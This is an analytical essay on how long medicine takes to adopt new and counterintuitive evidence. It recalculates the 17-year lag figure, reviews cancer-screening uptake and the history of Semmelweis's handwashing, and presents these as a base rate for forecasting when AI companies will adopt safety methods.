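# How long medicine took to adopt counterintuitive evidence, and what that implies for AI safety practice

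## What an adoption lag is and how it becomes a base rate

Doctors often change what they do long after the evidence for the change appears. An adoption lag is the time between a stated starting event, such as the publication of a trial, and a stated level of use in practice. Lags have ranged from weeks to decades. The usual example of a long lag is hand disinfection, which Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors in 1840s Vienna to practise before examining women in labour.

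Researchers keep proposing ways to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer, and anyone who plans around those proposals would like to know how soon AI companies will adopt them. Knowing how long a profession takes to change its practice when a finding contradicts what it believes may help forecast this. Here, an AI company is a firm that trains its own large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety method is a technique or procedure that such a company uses in training, testing or release to make its models less likely to cause harm, such as asking outside experts to try to misuse a model before its release.

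### Where the clock starts and stops

To measure an adoption lag, a researcher has to choose when it starts and when it ends. It can start when someone first notices an effect, when the first good trial appears, or when someone first pools the trials. It can end when a guideline recommends the treatment, when the treatment is first used, when half of eligible patients receive it, or when nearly all do.

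An invented case shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose surgeons have always kept patients in bed for ten days after a certain operation, because rest seems obviously good for a wound. In 1975 a ward runs out of beds and gets its patients walking the next morning, and a surgeon there reports that they heal faster. In 1985 the first good randomised trial, which assigns patients to bed or to walking by chance, confirms the report. A national guideline recommends early walking in 1988, and a research team pools all the trials in 1991. One patient in ten gets up early in 1989, half do in 1997, and nine in ten do in 2005.

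| Clock starts at | Guideline (1988) | Half of patients (1997) | Nine in ten patients (2005) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First observation (1975) | 13 years | 22 years | 30 years |
| First good trial (1985) | 3 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| First synthesis (1991) | −3 years | 6 years | 14 years |

A critic of the surgeons could quote a lag of 30 years and their professional society could quote 3, and both would have the dates right. Someone who wanted a figure in between could use the 12 years from the trial until half of patients received the practice. First use is an odder endpoint, because the crowded ward was already using the practice ten years before the trial.

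Negative lags like the one in the table occur in practice. *Factors associated with the speed and scope of diffusion of COVID-19 therapeutics*, a study of treatment across a nationwide health system, found that doctors often took up and dropped drugs in response to preprints and social media, before peer-reviewed publication or any guideline.

Published estimates of medical lags differ partly for the same reason as the cells of the table. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, list several. One puts the time from trial publication to guideline at 6 to 13 years. Another, also from publication to guideline, runs from 0 to 49 years with a median of 8. A third starts with the research that made a drug possible, stops when the drug reaches the market, and averages 28 years. The familiar statement that research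 takes 17 years to reach practice hides this dependence on the specialty and the benchmark, as Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) argue in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*

For their own planned study, Alper and colleagues define the lag in advance. It starts on the earliest day anyone could read a trial's results, whether in a journal, a preprint or a trial registry, and ends at the first published recommendation that used those results. The rule is clear enough for a second team to repeat, but it measures adoption in guidelines, which the researchers concede are only a stand-in for practice. Doctors may ignore a guideline, and marketing or teaching can spread a result without one.

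A badly chosen start date can also put the blame for a delay on the wrong people. The best-studied case is hybrid corn, grown from a controlled cross of inbred lines, which yielded some 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with it by 1936, but parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that good ones began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s. Southern farmers also switched more slowly once they had the seed, but most of the twelve-year gap arose before they could buy it. The same problem occurs in medicine when a trial appears before hospitals can obtain the drug or the equipment. A careful researcher therefore states which study counts as the landmark trial, the one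 that made the evidence good enough to act on, and whether doctors could have acted on it at the time.

### Uptake and the S-shaped curve

Uptake is the share of eligible patients, practitioners or organisations receiving or using a practice at a given time. The figure depends on which of these groups is counted. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed when he first tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried it was much higher than the share of acres planted with it. Similarly, a surgeon who has tried a new technique once counts as an adopter in a survey of surgeons but adds only one case to a count of operations.

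Plotted against time, uptake usually traces an S. It climbs slowly, speeds up until about the midpoint, and levels off. Griliches found this shape in hybrid corn and in farm machinery, noted that it also appears when doctors take up new drugs, and reduced each curve to three numbers: the date at which it begins, its slope, and its ceiling. A common formula for such a curve is the logistic,

U(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

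where U is uptake in year t, K is the ceiling, m is the year in which uptake reaches half the ceiling, and b is the slope. With b equal to 1, uptake goes from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling in four years; with b equal to 0.5 it needs eight. Early walking in the invented case has a slope of about 0.27 and would need between 14 and 15.

One explanation for the S shape is that people respond both to outside pressure, such as advertising or regulation, and to the example of others who have already adopted. The Bass model, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales, expresses this as a formula. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, new adoption per unit of time is (p + qF)(1 − F), where p is the strength of outside pressure and q is the strength of imitation. At the start, F is close to zero, so nearly all adoption comes from outside pressure. Adoption speeds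 up as imitation adds to that pressure, then slows as fewer people remain to adopt.

Dunn, Braithwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Nation-scale adoption of new medicines by doctors*, fitted this model to monthly prescriptions of 103 commonly used drugs in Australia and found a close fit. For 84 of the drugs, imitation outweighed outside pressure, which produces the S-curve. For the other 19, outside pressure was stronger, and in that case the model has adoption fastest on the first day and slowing from then on. *Experience of Supporting Telemedicine Networks With the Collegium System* reviewed earlier counts of remote consultations in North America and found little sign of an S-curve.

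The level at which an adoption curve flattens matters as much as how fast it rises. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrid corn levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent of acreage because the seed did not pay for itself on poor land. An analyst who waited for 90 percent there would have recorded an endless lag, even though farmers had finished deciding. Other curves have stayed low for less clear reasons. *Unveiling the Chasm in Japanese robot-assisted surgery diffusion* reports that four kinds of operation in Japan had not passed 16 percent robotic use by fiscal 2023. Nobody can yet tell whether their adoption is still rising slowly or has levelled off.

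A curve for a whole population is also a poor guide to when any one member adopted. Hybrid seed went from the experimental stage, about 1927, to almost universal use in Iowa in a little over ten years. Ryan and Gross thought this extremely rapid in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*. Yet some farmers were using the seed ten years or more before others.

### Stopping a practice

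De-adoption is giving up an established practice after evidence shows that it does not help or does harm. The evidence is typically a medical reversal, which is a finding, usually from a randomised trial, that the practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less. For example, doctors once gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and a trial then found evidence against the treatment. The de-adoption lag is the time from such a trial until use of the practice has fallen to a stated fraction of its former level.

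Research on abandoning practices is newer and more scattered than research on adopting them. Everett Rogers's standard book on how new ideas spread has 550 pages, and *The Law of Attrition* counts five about people giving up an innovation. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) found 43 terms for abandoning a practice in 109 publications. "Disinvest" appeared in 39 percent of them and "de-adopt" in 3 percent, so a search for any single term misses most of the evidence.

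De-adoption sometimes follows the S-curve upside down. In the invented case, every patient who walks early is a patient not kept in bed, so one curve falls exactly as the other rises. Niven and colleagues class that kind of change as replacement. The psychology differs in a plain reversal, which leaves the doctor with nothing new to offer. *Defining and conceptualizing outcomes for de-implementation* (Prusaczyk, Swindle and Curran, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who knows that an antibiotic will not help but may still prescribe it when the patient insists. The paper also separates the first decision to stop from how far stopping has spread through a health system, and both from whether it lasts, since a practice can come back. A de-adoption lag that ends when the first hospital stops and one that ends when most have stopped are as far apart as the 3 and the 30 in the table.

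### What makes a finding counterintuitive

A finding is counterintuitive if it contradicts what practitioners in the field believed when it appeared. A result that surprises the public but not the specialists does not count. The definition uses beliefs from the time because later practice can make a finding look obvious. Early walking after surgery seems like common sense to anyone whose hospital already does it, and a reader who starts from that view will attribute the surgeons' delay to laziness.

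Psychologists call this error hindsight bias. In a 1982 passage quoted in the forum essay *Hindsight bias*, Baruch Fischhoff warned that people who look back tend to underestimate the surprises the past held. The essay's remedy is to write predictions down in advance, and social scientists have begun to do so. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, compared forecasts with results across 100 research projects. The average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect but usually too high, and expertise in the field did not make forecasters more accurate. Records like these make it possible to measure surprise as the distance between the forecast and the result. Older medical cases rarely have such records, so surprise has to be estimated from textbooks, editorials and surveys from the years before the finding.

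The reasoning can also be circular. If a historian calls a finding counterintuitive because doctors were slow to accept it, counterintuitive findings will have long lags by definition. Doctors can also be slow to adopt practices that nobody doubts. Gambrah-Lyles, Cole and Ramsey (2026), in *Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis*, describe clinics that lag in preparing teenage patients for the move to adult care. They attribute the lag not to disbelief but to work that takes time, earns little money and is no particular person's job.

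### Base rates and reference classes

A builder tells a family that a new kitchen will take six weeks. The family asks ten neighbours who have had kitchens done, and seven of them waited more than ten weeks. Seven in ten is a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. The ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of cases the family chose for comparison. If the family plans to move a wall and only four of the neighbours did, those four may be the better reference class, though four is a small sample.

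Adoption lags become a base rate in the same way. For the 103 Australian drugs, Dunn and colleagues found a median of 8.2 years from first prescription to near-peak use. A quarter of the drugs took less than 4.9 years and a quarter took more than 12.1. Someone estimating the lag for the next new drug in Australia, knowing nothing else about it, could reasonably start from those figures.

These adoption times would transfer badly to many other questions, however, mainly because few new drugs require doctors to give up a belief. The times are measured from a drug's first subsidised prescription, so they omit the years between trial and pharmacy. They end when the drug reaches 95 percent of its own peak use, which may be a small share of the patients who could benefit. The longest, 23 years for the antifungal fluconazole, is the model's projection, since the data cover only 18 years. All 103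 drugs became common enough to study, so the set excludes those that never did. Fast adoption also does not show that doctors judged well. The painkiller rofecoxib came close to its peak in under two years and was later withdrawn or restricted around the world as unsafe.

Even within one specialty, the choice of reference class can determine the forecast. The clinics that were slow to prepare teenagers for adult care quickly adopted new multiple sclerosis drugs, which came into widespread use within five years of approval. Gambrah-Lyles and colleagues attribute the difference to who makes the decision and whether they can see the result. One neurologist can prescribe a drug and watch its effect on a scan. A handover to adult care needs two clinics to cooperate, and its benefits appear years later, when another clinic is treating the patient. A forecaster who used "advances in childhood multiple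 sclerosis care" as the reference class would average two quite different adoption speeds.

Anyone forecasting adoption by AI companies faces that choice with far fewer adopters to count. If the field consists of five companies, each one that adopts a safety method raises uptake by 20 percentage points, so the adoption curve won't be smooth. Some safety methods, such as a change to training that one team can make and then measure, are more like the drugs. A procedure that several departments have to agree on, and whose benefit is accidents that never happen, is more like the handover.

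## Where the 17-year figure comes from

The best-known figure for how long medicine takes to adopt new evidence is 17 years. It comes from Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), a six-page review that mainly argues for using computers to bring trial results to doctors. In 2001 the Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm*, an influential report on American health care, cited the review for a lag of about 15 to 20 years between the discovery of a better treatment and its routine use.

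The review contains two numbers that later writers have often confused. Balas and Boren calculated 15.6 years from the uptake of nine medical procedures. They reached 17 years, which depends on the 15.6-year figure, by adding up the lengths of the stages a study passes through on its way to patients. They took most of those lengths from other people's research.

### Nine procedures and a straight line

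For each procedure, Balas and Boren named a landmark trial and found a published figure for the share of eligible Americans who were getting it. They divided that share by the years since the trial. Flu vaccination, for example, had reached 55 percent of eligible Americans 29 years after a 1968 trial, a gain of 1.9 percentage points a year. The nine rates average 3.2 points a year. At that pace, a practice that starts from zero takes 15.6 years to reach half of eligible patients.

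They chose the 50 percent threshold themselves, and asked in the review whether it was an acceptable measure of success. A threshold of 80 percent would have given a figure of 25 years.

They do not give the years of their usage figures, but their reference list dates every source, which is enough to redo the calculation. In the table below, the trial dates and percentages are theirs, and the other numbers follow by arithmetic. The last column does not depend on the assumption of steady growth, only on whether a procedure had passed 50 percent use by the time of the survey.

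| Procedure | Landmark trial | Use (year of source) | Points gained per year | Years to 50% at that rate | Years to 50% from the survey alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26.4 | at most 29 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45.0 | more than 18 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28.1 | more than 20 |
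| Eye exams for diabetic patients | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 20.8 | more than 16 |
| Beta blockers after heart attacks | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12.1 | at most 15 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 10.7 | at most 15 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8.5 | at most 11 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 17.6 | more than 6 |
| Foot care for diabetic patients | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 12.5 | more than 5 |
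| Mean | | | 3.2 | 20.2 | |

Recalculating the average rate gives the published figure, but one of the dates behind it is wrong. Balas and Boren put the foot-care trial in 1993, but the paper they cite for it, on preventing amputations by educating diabetic patients, appeared in 1989. Counting from 1989, foot care gained 2.2 points a year instead of 4.0. This lowers the average rate to 3.0 and raises the time to reach half of patients from 15.6 to 16.7 years, which is close to 17 only by coincidence.

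### Averaging rates and averaging times

Dividing 50 by the average rate underestimates the average time when practices spread at different rates. Suppose one practice gains 5 points a year and another gains 1. They reach half of their patients after 10 and 50 years, so the average time is 30 years. But their average rate is 3 points a year, and 50 divided by 3 is just under 17. A very slow practice can add decades to the average time but lowers the average rate only a little, because its own rate cannot fall below zero.

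The same thing happens with any set of unequal rates. If the rates are r₁ to rₙ, the times are 50/r₁ to 50/rₙ, and 50 divided by the mean rate is the harmonic mean of those times. A harmonic mean is smaller than the ordinary mean unless all the values are equal.

For the nine procedures, the ordinary mean is about 20 years and the median about 18. The times range from 8 years for cholesterol screening to 45 for clot-dissolving drugs. Correcting the foot-care date moves both the mean and the median to about 21. The 45-year figure strongly affects the mean, and it is based on a 1989 press release about the approval of one such drug. Without clot-dissolving drugs, and with the foot-care date left as printed, the mean is 17 years.

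The average rate is useful for describing the nine procedures as a group. If all nine trials had appeared in the same year and uptake had grown steadily, average uptake would have reached 50 percent after 15.6 years, though only four of the nine procedures would have reached 50 percent by then. A forecaster who wants to know how long one more practice will take needs each procedure's time instead, and so should start from about 20 years if the rest of the method holds.

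### Why one survey is not enough

The rest of the method assumes that uptake rises in a straight line from zero. Uptake more often follows an S-curve, so the estimate depends on when the survey was done. For example, if a practice follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, a midpoint at year 15 and a slope of 0.3, half of patients receive it after exactly 15 years. A researcher who surveys it in year 5 finds 5 percent uptake, and a straight line from zero through that point reaches 50 percent after 53 years. A survey in year 10 finds 18 percent uptake and gives an estimate of 27 years. A survey in year 20 finds 82 percent and gives an estimate of 12 years.

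Five of the nine procedures were still below 50 percent when the surveys took place, so their times are straight-line projections. These cases are censored, meaning that observation ended before they reached 50 percent and only a minimum lag is known. If the five were in the early part of an S-shaped adoption curve, the straight line overestimates how long they would take. If they had levelled off for good, any projected time is wrong because they would never reach 50 percent.

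Without the straight line, the table doesn't show whether the typical procedure took more or less than 15 years. Cholesterol screening, beta blockers and mammography took 15 years or less. Clot-dissolving drugs, pneumococcal vaccination and eye exams took more than 16. Flu vaccination, the stool test and foot care could have taken more or less than 15.

The assumption that use started at zero is doubtful too. The 1968 flu trial compared a live vaccine with a killed one, so flu vaccine already existed. The trial cited for eye exams tested a treatment for damaged retinas, but the usage figure counts patients who had a yearly eye exam. Doctors could have offered those exams before the trial.

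A head start changes the estimate most for procedures that were still below 50 percent use. If 10 percent of people were already taking the stool test in 1986, its use rose only 7 points by 1992, and at that rate it would take 34 years to reach 50 percent instead of 18. For a procedure already above 50 percent, a head start shortens the estimate slightly.

### From 15.6 years to 17

Balas and Boren got 17 years by adding up the time a study takes to go from completion through publication and indexing to reviews and textbooks, and finally to patients. They used a minimum of 6.3 years, taken from earlier studies, for trial results to reach reviews and textbooks. They then subtracted this from their own estimate of 15.6 years for trial results to reach patients, which left 9.3 years for the last stage, from textbooks to patients. Adding the year or so it takes to publish a finished study brings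 the total to about 17 years.

In 2011 a group of researchers reviewed the studies of time lags in medicine. They found 23 papers but could compare few of them, because researchers had timed different things between different points. Only the review by Balas and Boren measured the time until use in practice. The other papers used an endpoint that is easier to date, such as a publication, a guideline or a drug approval.

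The reviewers also objected to the sum. Most of the 6.3 years comes from a study of heart attack treatments that gives a range of 6 to 13 years, and Balas and Boren used only the low end. The reviewers wrote that using the whole range makes the estimate 17 to 23 years.

They were right about the range, but a total of 23 years does not follow from it. The 9.3 years came from subtracting the length of the earlier stage from 15.6 years. If results take longer to reach textbooks, less of the 15.6 years remains for them to get from textbooks to patients, and the total stays at 17. The total would rise to 23 only if somebody had timed the last stage separately and found 9.3 years. The averaging problem is a better reason to raise the total. Using the mean time of 20 years instead of 15.6 brings it to between 21 and 22.

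Other researchers have also arrived at 17 years, but they measured different intervals, so their agreement doesn't confirm how long it takes to get from a trial to a patient. One project traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. The spans ran from 13 to 21 years, and three of the five advances took 17. Another source gives 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it. The reviewers wondered whether the agreement was a coincidence, and suggested that citation indexes and people's memories may not go back far enough to capture much longer lags, which would keep all such estimates below a similar limit.

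Estimates of what research is worth depend on the lag. Researchers who valued British heart disease research assumed a lag of 17 years and put the yearly return from better health at 9 percent. The return would have been 13 percent with a lag of 10 years and 6 percent with a lag of 25.

A similar study, *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, used a lag of 15 years, which is also a sum. Its largest part, 8 years, is the mean age of 4,407 papers cited in 22 cancer guidelines. The researchers added about 7 years for the time from grant to publication and from guideline to use. But a cited paper's age can be longer than the time it waited for its first recommendation. A guideline that still cites a 30-year-old trial raises the mean, even if doctors have followed that trial for 25 years.

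### Five cancer practices

Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021), in *Revisiting time to translation*, observed the lag more directly. They asked whether the 17-year figure held for cancer and whether two decades of effort had shortened the lag. They kept the 50 percent mark but looked for the year each practice reached it, rather than projecting from a single survey.

The researchers looked for a landmark study by searching the guidelines' references for the earliest trial that showed a benefit, then checked their choice with government scientists. Two of the five practices concern the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers.

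| Practice | Landmark study | First guideline | Reached 50% | Lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mammography | 1971 | 1980 | 1992 | 21 |
| Doctors' advice to quit smoking | 1979 | 1996 | 1992 | 13 |
| Bowel cancer screening | 1993 | 1996 | 2008 | 15 |
| HPV test alongside a smear test | 1999 | 2004 | 2013 | 14 |
| HPV vaccination | 2002 | 2006 | 2016 | 14 |

The mean is a little over 15 years, which Khan and colleagues call a marginal improvement. The role of guidelines varied. Doctors were already advising most of their patients who smoked to quit four years before the first guideline recommended it. The guideline for bowel cancer screening came only three years after the trial, but uptake took another twelve. Khan and colleagues attribute that delay to insurance cover, the supply of tests and people who could perform them, and confusing screening schedules.

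Several of the end dates are approximate. The first national figures on smoking advice are from 1992, when the share was already 51 percent, so the delay was at most 13 years. The bowel cancer trial tested the stool test, but the uptake figure also counts people who had either of two flexible-scope examinations. That figure also combines groups whose uptake differed widely. White Americans reached 50 percent in 2005, 12 years after the trial, while Hispanic Americans did not reach it until 2018, 25 years after the trial.

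The measured lag for HPV vaccination depends on the data source. Uptake was 50 percent in 2016 and 51 percent in 2018 according to surveys of adolescents, but 30 percent in 2018 according to health plans' records. A researcher who relied on the health plans' records would have had to list the vaccine as a censored case with a lag of more than 16 years.

There were no national figures for the HPV test, so Khan and colleagues used data from Minnesota and Maryland. An earlier version of the analysis used figures from New Mexico and projected that the test would reach half of women in 2022, a lag of 23 years. The mean lag for the five practices was then 17 years. It fell to 15 because the data came from different states, so the drop is weak evidence that medicine has become faster.

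The choice of practices also favours short lags. All five had reached 50 percent uptake, and Khan and colleagues left out lung cancer screening, which had a new guideline and uptake below 5 percent. They suggest that the newer practices spread faster, but their data ended in 2018 and the vaccine trial appeared in 2002, so a completed lag for the vaccine could be at most 16 years. Smoking advice had the shortest lag of all, although its landmark study dates from 1979.

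Mammography is in both sets of cases, with a lag of 10.7 years in Balas and Boren and 21 years in Khan and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from the start date. Khan and colleagues start in 1971, when the first American trial reported that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer. Balas and Boren start from a 1982 paper on the longer follow-up of the same trial. Half of women were having mammograms about 10 years after 1982, so the straight-line projection was very close. The same method would have projected 18 years from 1971, when the true figure was 21. Moving mammography's start date back to 1971 in the nine-procedure table, and correcting foot care as well, raises the original 15.6 years to 18.

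### How much of the figure survives

The 17-year figure is repeated far more often than the calculation behind it. Thomson and colleagues found in April 2025 that 2,237 articles had cited the review by Balas and Boren. They examined the 135 English-language articles that had cited it since the start of 2024. Of these, 77 gave the 17-year figure and another 28 cited the review for the general point that adoption takes too long, for a combined 78 percent.

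Specialists also repeat the 17-year figure. Khan and colleagues list the 2011 review of time lags among works that also estimated 17 years, although that review concluded that the lag could not be adequately quantified. *So what?* (Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues, November 2025) repeats the figure alongside the newer range of 13 to 21 years.

The same article describes a much faster change. Doctors had long believed that patients with HIV needed weeks or months of preparation before starting drug treatment. Studies in 2015 and 2016 showed that clinics could start treatment almost at once, and the World Health Organization recommended this in July 2017. By 2018 the vast majority of patients in the hardest-hit parts of Africa were starting treatment within days of diagnosis. The 17-year average would have been a poor forecast of how long this finding took to reach practice, even though the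 finding contradicted standard practice.

Thomson and colleagues want researchers to stop quoting the figure because, they argue, the review does not support a single lag for all of medicine. The recalculation supports their objection. They mistakenly describe the 17 years as an average over several studies, when it is a sum of stages, but correcting this mistake strengthens their case.

They also object that the evidence is 25 years old and predates smartphones, social media and most of the methods that health systems now use to plan changes in practice. This objection is weaker. The evidence may be out of date, but its age does not show that lags have become shorter, and the cancer cases that ran into the 2010s still took about 14 years. Alper and colleagues say they do not know whether the 17-year figure still holds. Their own study, which will follow 159 reports of trials of anaemia drugs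 for kidney patients, will not settle the question, because it follows evidence only as far as guidelines and covers only trials that a guideline has already used.

They also object that nobody has worked out how fast adoption ought to be. Some delay gives people time to check a result or adapt a practice to local conditions, and during the COVID-19 pandemic some doctors adopted ivermectin, an unproven treatment, too quickly. The objection is a good reason not to treat every year of a lag as waste, but it doesn't change how long the lag is.

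The evidence still supports a rough estimate. American health practices that reached half of the eligible people commonly took ten to twenty years from the landmark trial to do so, and some took less. For practices that had not reached half, the evidence gives only a minimum time. A forecaster could reasonably use 15 or 20 years as a starting point for another screening test or vaccine in the same health system, with a wide margin on both sides.

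The 17-year figure is a much worse starting point for findings that doctors did not believe. Seven of the nine procedures, and all five of the cancer practices, are vaccinations, screening tests, check-ups or advice. Clinics have to reach large numbers of people who mostly feel well, and somebody has to pay for the work. That can take decades even when every doctor accepts the evidence. Neither study recorded what doctors believed before the trials, so neither can show how much of the lag, if any, was due to disbelief.

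## Handwashing in maternity wards

Hand disinfection in maternity wards differs from the nine procedures and the five cancer practices because many doctors plainly did not believe the finding behind it. The finding concerned childbed (puerperal) fever, an infection that set in within about three days of a birth and often killed within the week. Bacteria on the hands and instruments of birth attendants caused much of it, but nobody knew that in the 1840s. Most doctors on the European continent blamed miasma, a harmful quality of the air, along with the weather, fright and many other causes.

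### Warnings before Vienna

Alexander Gordon, a doctor in Aberdeen, lived through a childbed fever epidemic from December 1789 to March 1792. In a 1795 treatise, he showed that birth attendants could carry the infection from one patient to the next, as *Bacteriological research and ‘puerperal’ fever* (2025) recounts. In Boston, Oliver Wendell Holmes came to suspect this too in 1843.

Some of Gordon's readers valued him instead for his treatment of women who were already ill. William Hey, who described cases in Leeds from 1809 to 1812, adopted Gordon's plan of treatment, according to an 1816 review of Hey's book, *A Treatise on Puerperal Fever*. A Philadelphia publisher reprinted Gordon in an 1842 collection, *The History, Pathology, and Treatment of Puerperal Fever, and Crural Phlebitis*, and a notice of it praised his therapeutics and pathology. Charles Meigs, the professor who introduced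 the collection, rejected contagion altogether. Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran (2025), in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, quote his objection that a contagion ought not to strike pregnant and newly delivered women and spare everybody else.

British and Irish doctors were readier to believe it. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* (Kohn, 1960) lists their precautions. Charles White of Manchester asked for clean attendants, linen and instruments in 1773. In 1841 Storrs, a Sheffield doctor, told obstetricians to avoid post-mortems and patients with erysipelas, a skin infection, or else to disinfect themselves and change their clothes. By 1848, *Puerperal Fever; in What Way It May Originate from Erysipelas* (West) presented its cases as support for an existing opinion. A Dr Collins used chlorine against the fever at the Dublin Lying-in Hospital, and the fever disappeared.

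In *Treatment of Puerperal Fever* (1851), Murphy argued that such measures were justified whether or not the disease was contagious. If it was not, "precaution taken can do no harm", and if it was, neglecting precautions would do great harm.

The idea that hands spread childbed fever was therefore counterintuitive in Vienna and Paris but much less so in Dublin, so the British cases hardly belong in any estimate of how long doctors take to accept counterintuitive evidence.

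### Two clinics and a basin of chlorine

Vienna's maternity hospital was the largest in the world and had two clinics. From late 1840, doctors and medical students staffed the First Clinic, and midwives and their pupils staffed the Second. The day a woman arrived determined which clinic she gave birth in. The historian Irvine Loudon reports in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* that 9.8 percent of mothers died in the doctors' clinic from 1840 to 1846, compared with 3.6 percent in the midwives' clinic.

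Ignaz Semmelweis became assistant in the doctors' clinic in July 1846 and tested one explanation after another. He had women give birth on their sides, as they did in the midwives' clinic. A priest walked through the wards ringing a bell for the dying, and Semmelweis asked him to take another route in case the sound frightened the patients. Neither change helped.

In March 1847, Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died of sepsis after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. The damage in his body matched what Semmelweis had seen in the dead mothers. Doctors and students went straight from autopsies to women in labour, while the midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that hands were carrying "cadaverous particles" into the ward. By mid-May, he was making everyone in the doctors' clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution before attending to the women.

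The table gives the percentage of women who died, from the records that Semmelweis later published.

| Period | Conditions | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1784–1822 | One clinic, no routine autopsies | 1.3 (whole hospital) | |
| 1823–1832 | One clinic, routine autopsies | 5.3 (whole hospital) | |
| 1840–1846 | Two clinics, no chlorine | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| 1848 | Chlorine all year | 1.3 | 1.3 |
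| 1849–1858 | Semmelweis gone from March 1849 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 1854 alone | Worst year of that decade | 9.1 | 6.2 |

Vienna's death rate jumped in the 1820s, when Johann Klein took over the hospital from Lucas Boër, who had refused to teach obstetrics on corpses. *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on* (Noakes, Borresen and colleagues, 2007) used Dublin's maternity hospital as a control. Doctors there washed their hands and did not come to the ward from autopsies. The two hospitals had the same death rate until 1822, and Vienna's was clearly higher after that.

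Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the monthly figures and found that the death rate in the doctors' clinic fell from 11.3 to 4.9 percent in November 1846, six months before anyone washed in chlorine. This looks awkward for Semmelweis, who explained that another assistant, Franz Breit, held the post that winter and that Breit and his students seldom went to the morgue. Semmelweis took the post back on 20 March 1847 and resumed his dissections, and in April 18.3 percent of the mothers died. Stang and colleagues compare this to taking a patient off a suspect drug and then restarting it. With chlorine washing, the rate was 2.0 percent from June 1847 to February 1849.

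Stang and colleagues also checked whether the records might be misleading. In bad months before June 1847, the doctors' clinic moved sick women to other wards and did not count their deaths, so the early death rates are, if anything, too low. Hidden transfers could explain the improvement only if the clinic had moved out another 360 dying women in 1848, when it recorded 45 deaths. Healthier women may also have avoided the doctors' clinic because of its reputation, although Noakes and colleagues doubt that a woman could put off labour for a day. Such avoidance would better explain the gap between the clinics than the sudden fall in deaths within one of them.

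Noakes and colleagues count March 1848 as further support. Revolution had reached Vienna, the hospital had suspended the clinical teaching of medical students, and none of the 276 mothers died. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the death rate in February and April was only about 0.7 percent, and at that rate a month with 276 births would have no deaths roughly one time in six.

### Why doctors resisted

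By early 1849 the case for handwashing was strong, but few doctors outside Vienna had seen it. They had instead seen a December 1847 editorial by Semmelweis's friend Ferdinand von Hebra, which covered only the first seven months of handwashing. The heads of Europe's maternity clinics were invited to confirm or refute the results, and most of the replies were negative.

Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, argue that publishing so early hurt Semmelweis's case. The death rate for those seven months was 3.0 percent, more than twice the 1848 rate. In October the staff had examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb, washed with soap alone, and then examined twelve women in labour, of whom eleven died. Semmelweis realised only then that living patients could also be a source of infection, and that staff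 had to disinfect their hands between examinations.

Professor Levy in Copenhagen replied that the traces of matter under a doctor's fingernails were too small to kill anyone, and that the improvement was due to chance. Klein, Semmelweis's superior, also attributed the improvement to chance.

The doubters had a point, judging by the evidence from 1847. Death rates in the doctors' clinic had always varied widely, and Semmelweis's monthly figures include a similar lull without any chlorine. From March to September 1841, 51 of 1,612 women died, or 3.2 percent. Only a longer run of months with low death rates could rule out another lull, and Semmelweis had 21 such months by February 1849. But according to Lynøe and colleagues, the much better figures for 1848 were not published until 1861. They also found an error in the 1861 tables, which list 912 births in one month instead of 312. This lowers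 the death rate for the months just before the washing began from 7.8 to 5.6 percent, making the chlorine look less effective than it was.

Semmelweis could not say what the particles were or why such a small amount could kill. He also claimed more than he needed to by holding that decaying animal matter caused all childbed fever. A doctor might have accepted that matter from corpses caused some of it. Carl Braun, who succeeded him as assistant, listed thirty causes. Lynøe and colleagues think doctors would have accepted the results if Semmelweis had offered the wash as a procedure that worked and left out the theory.

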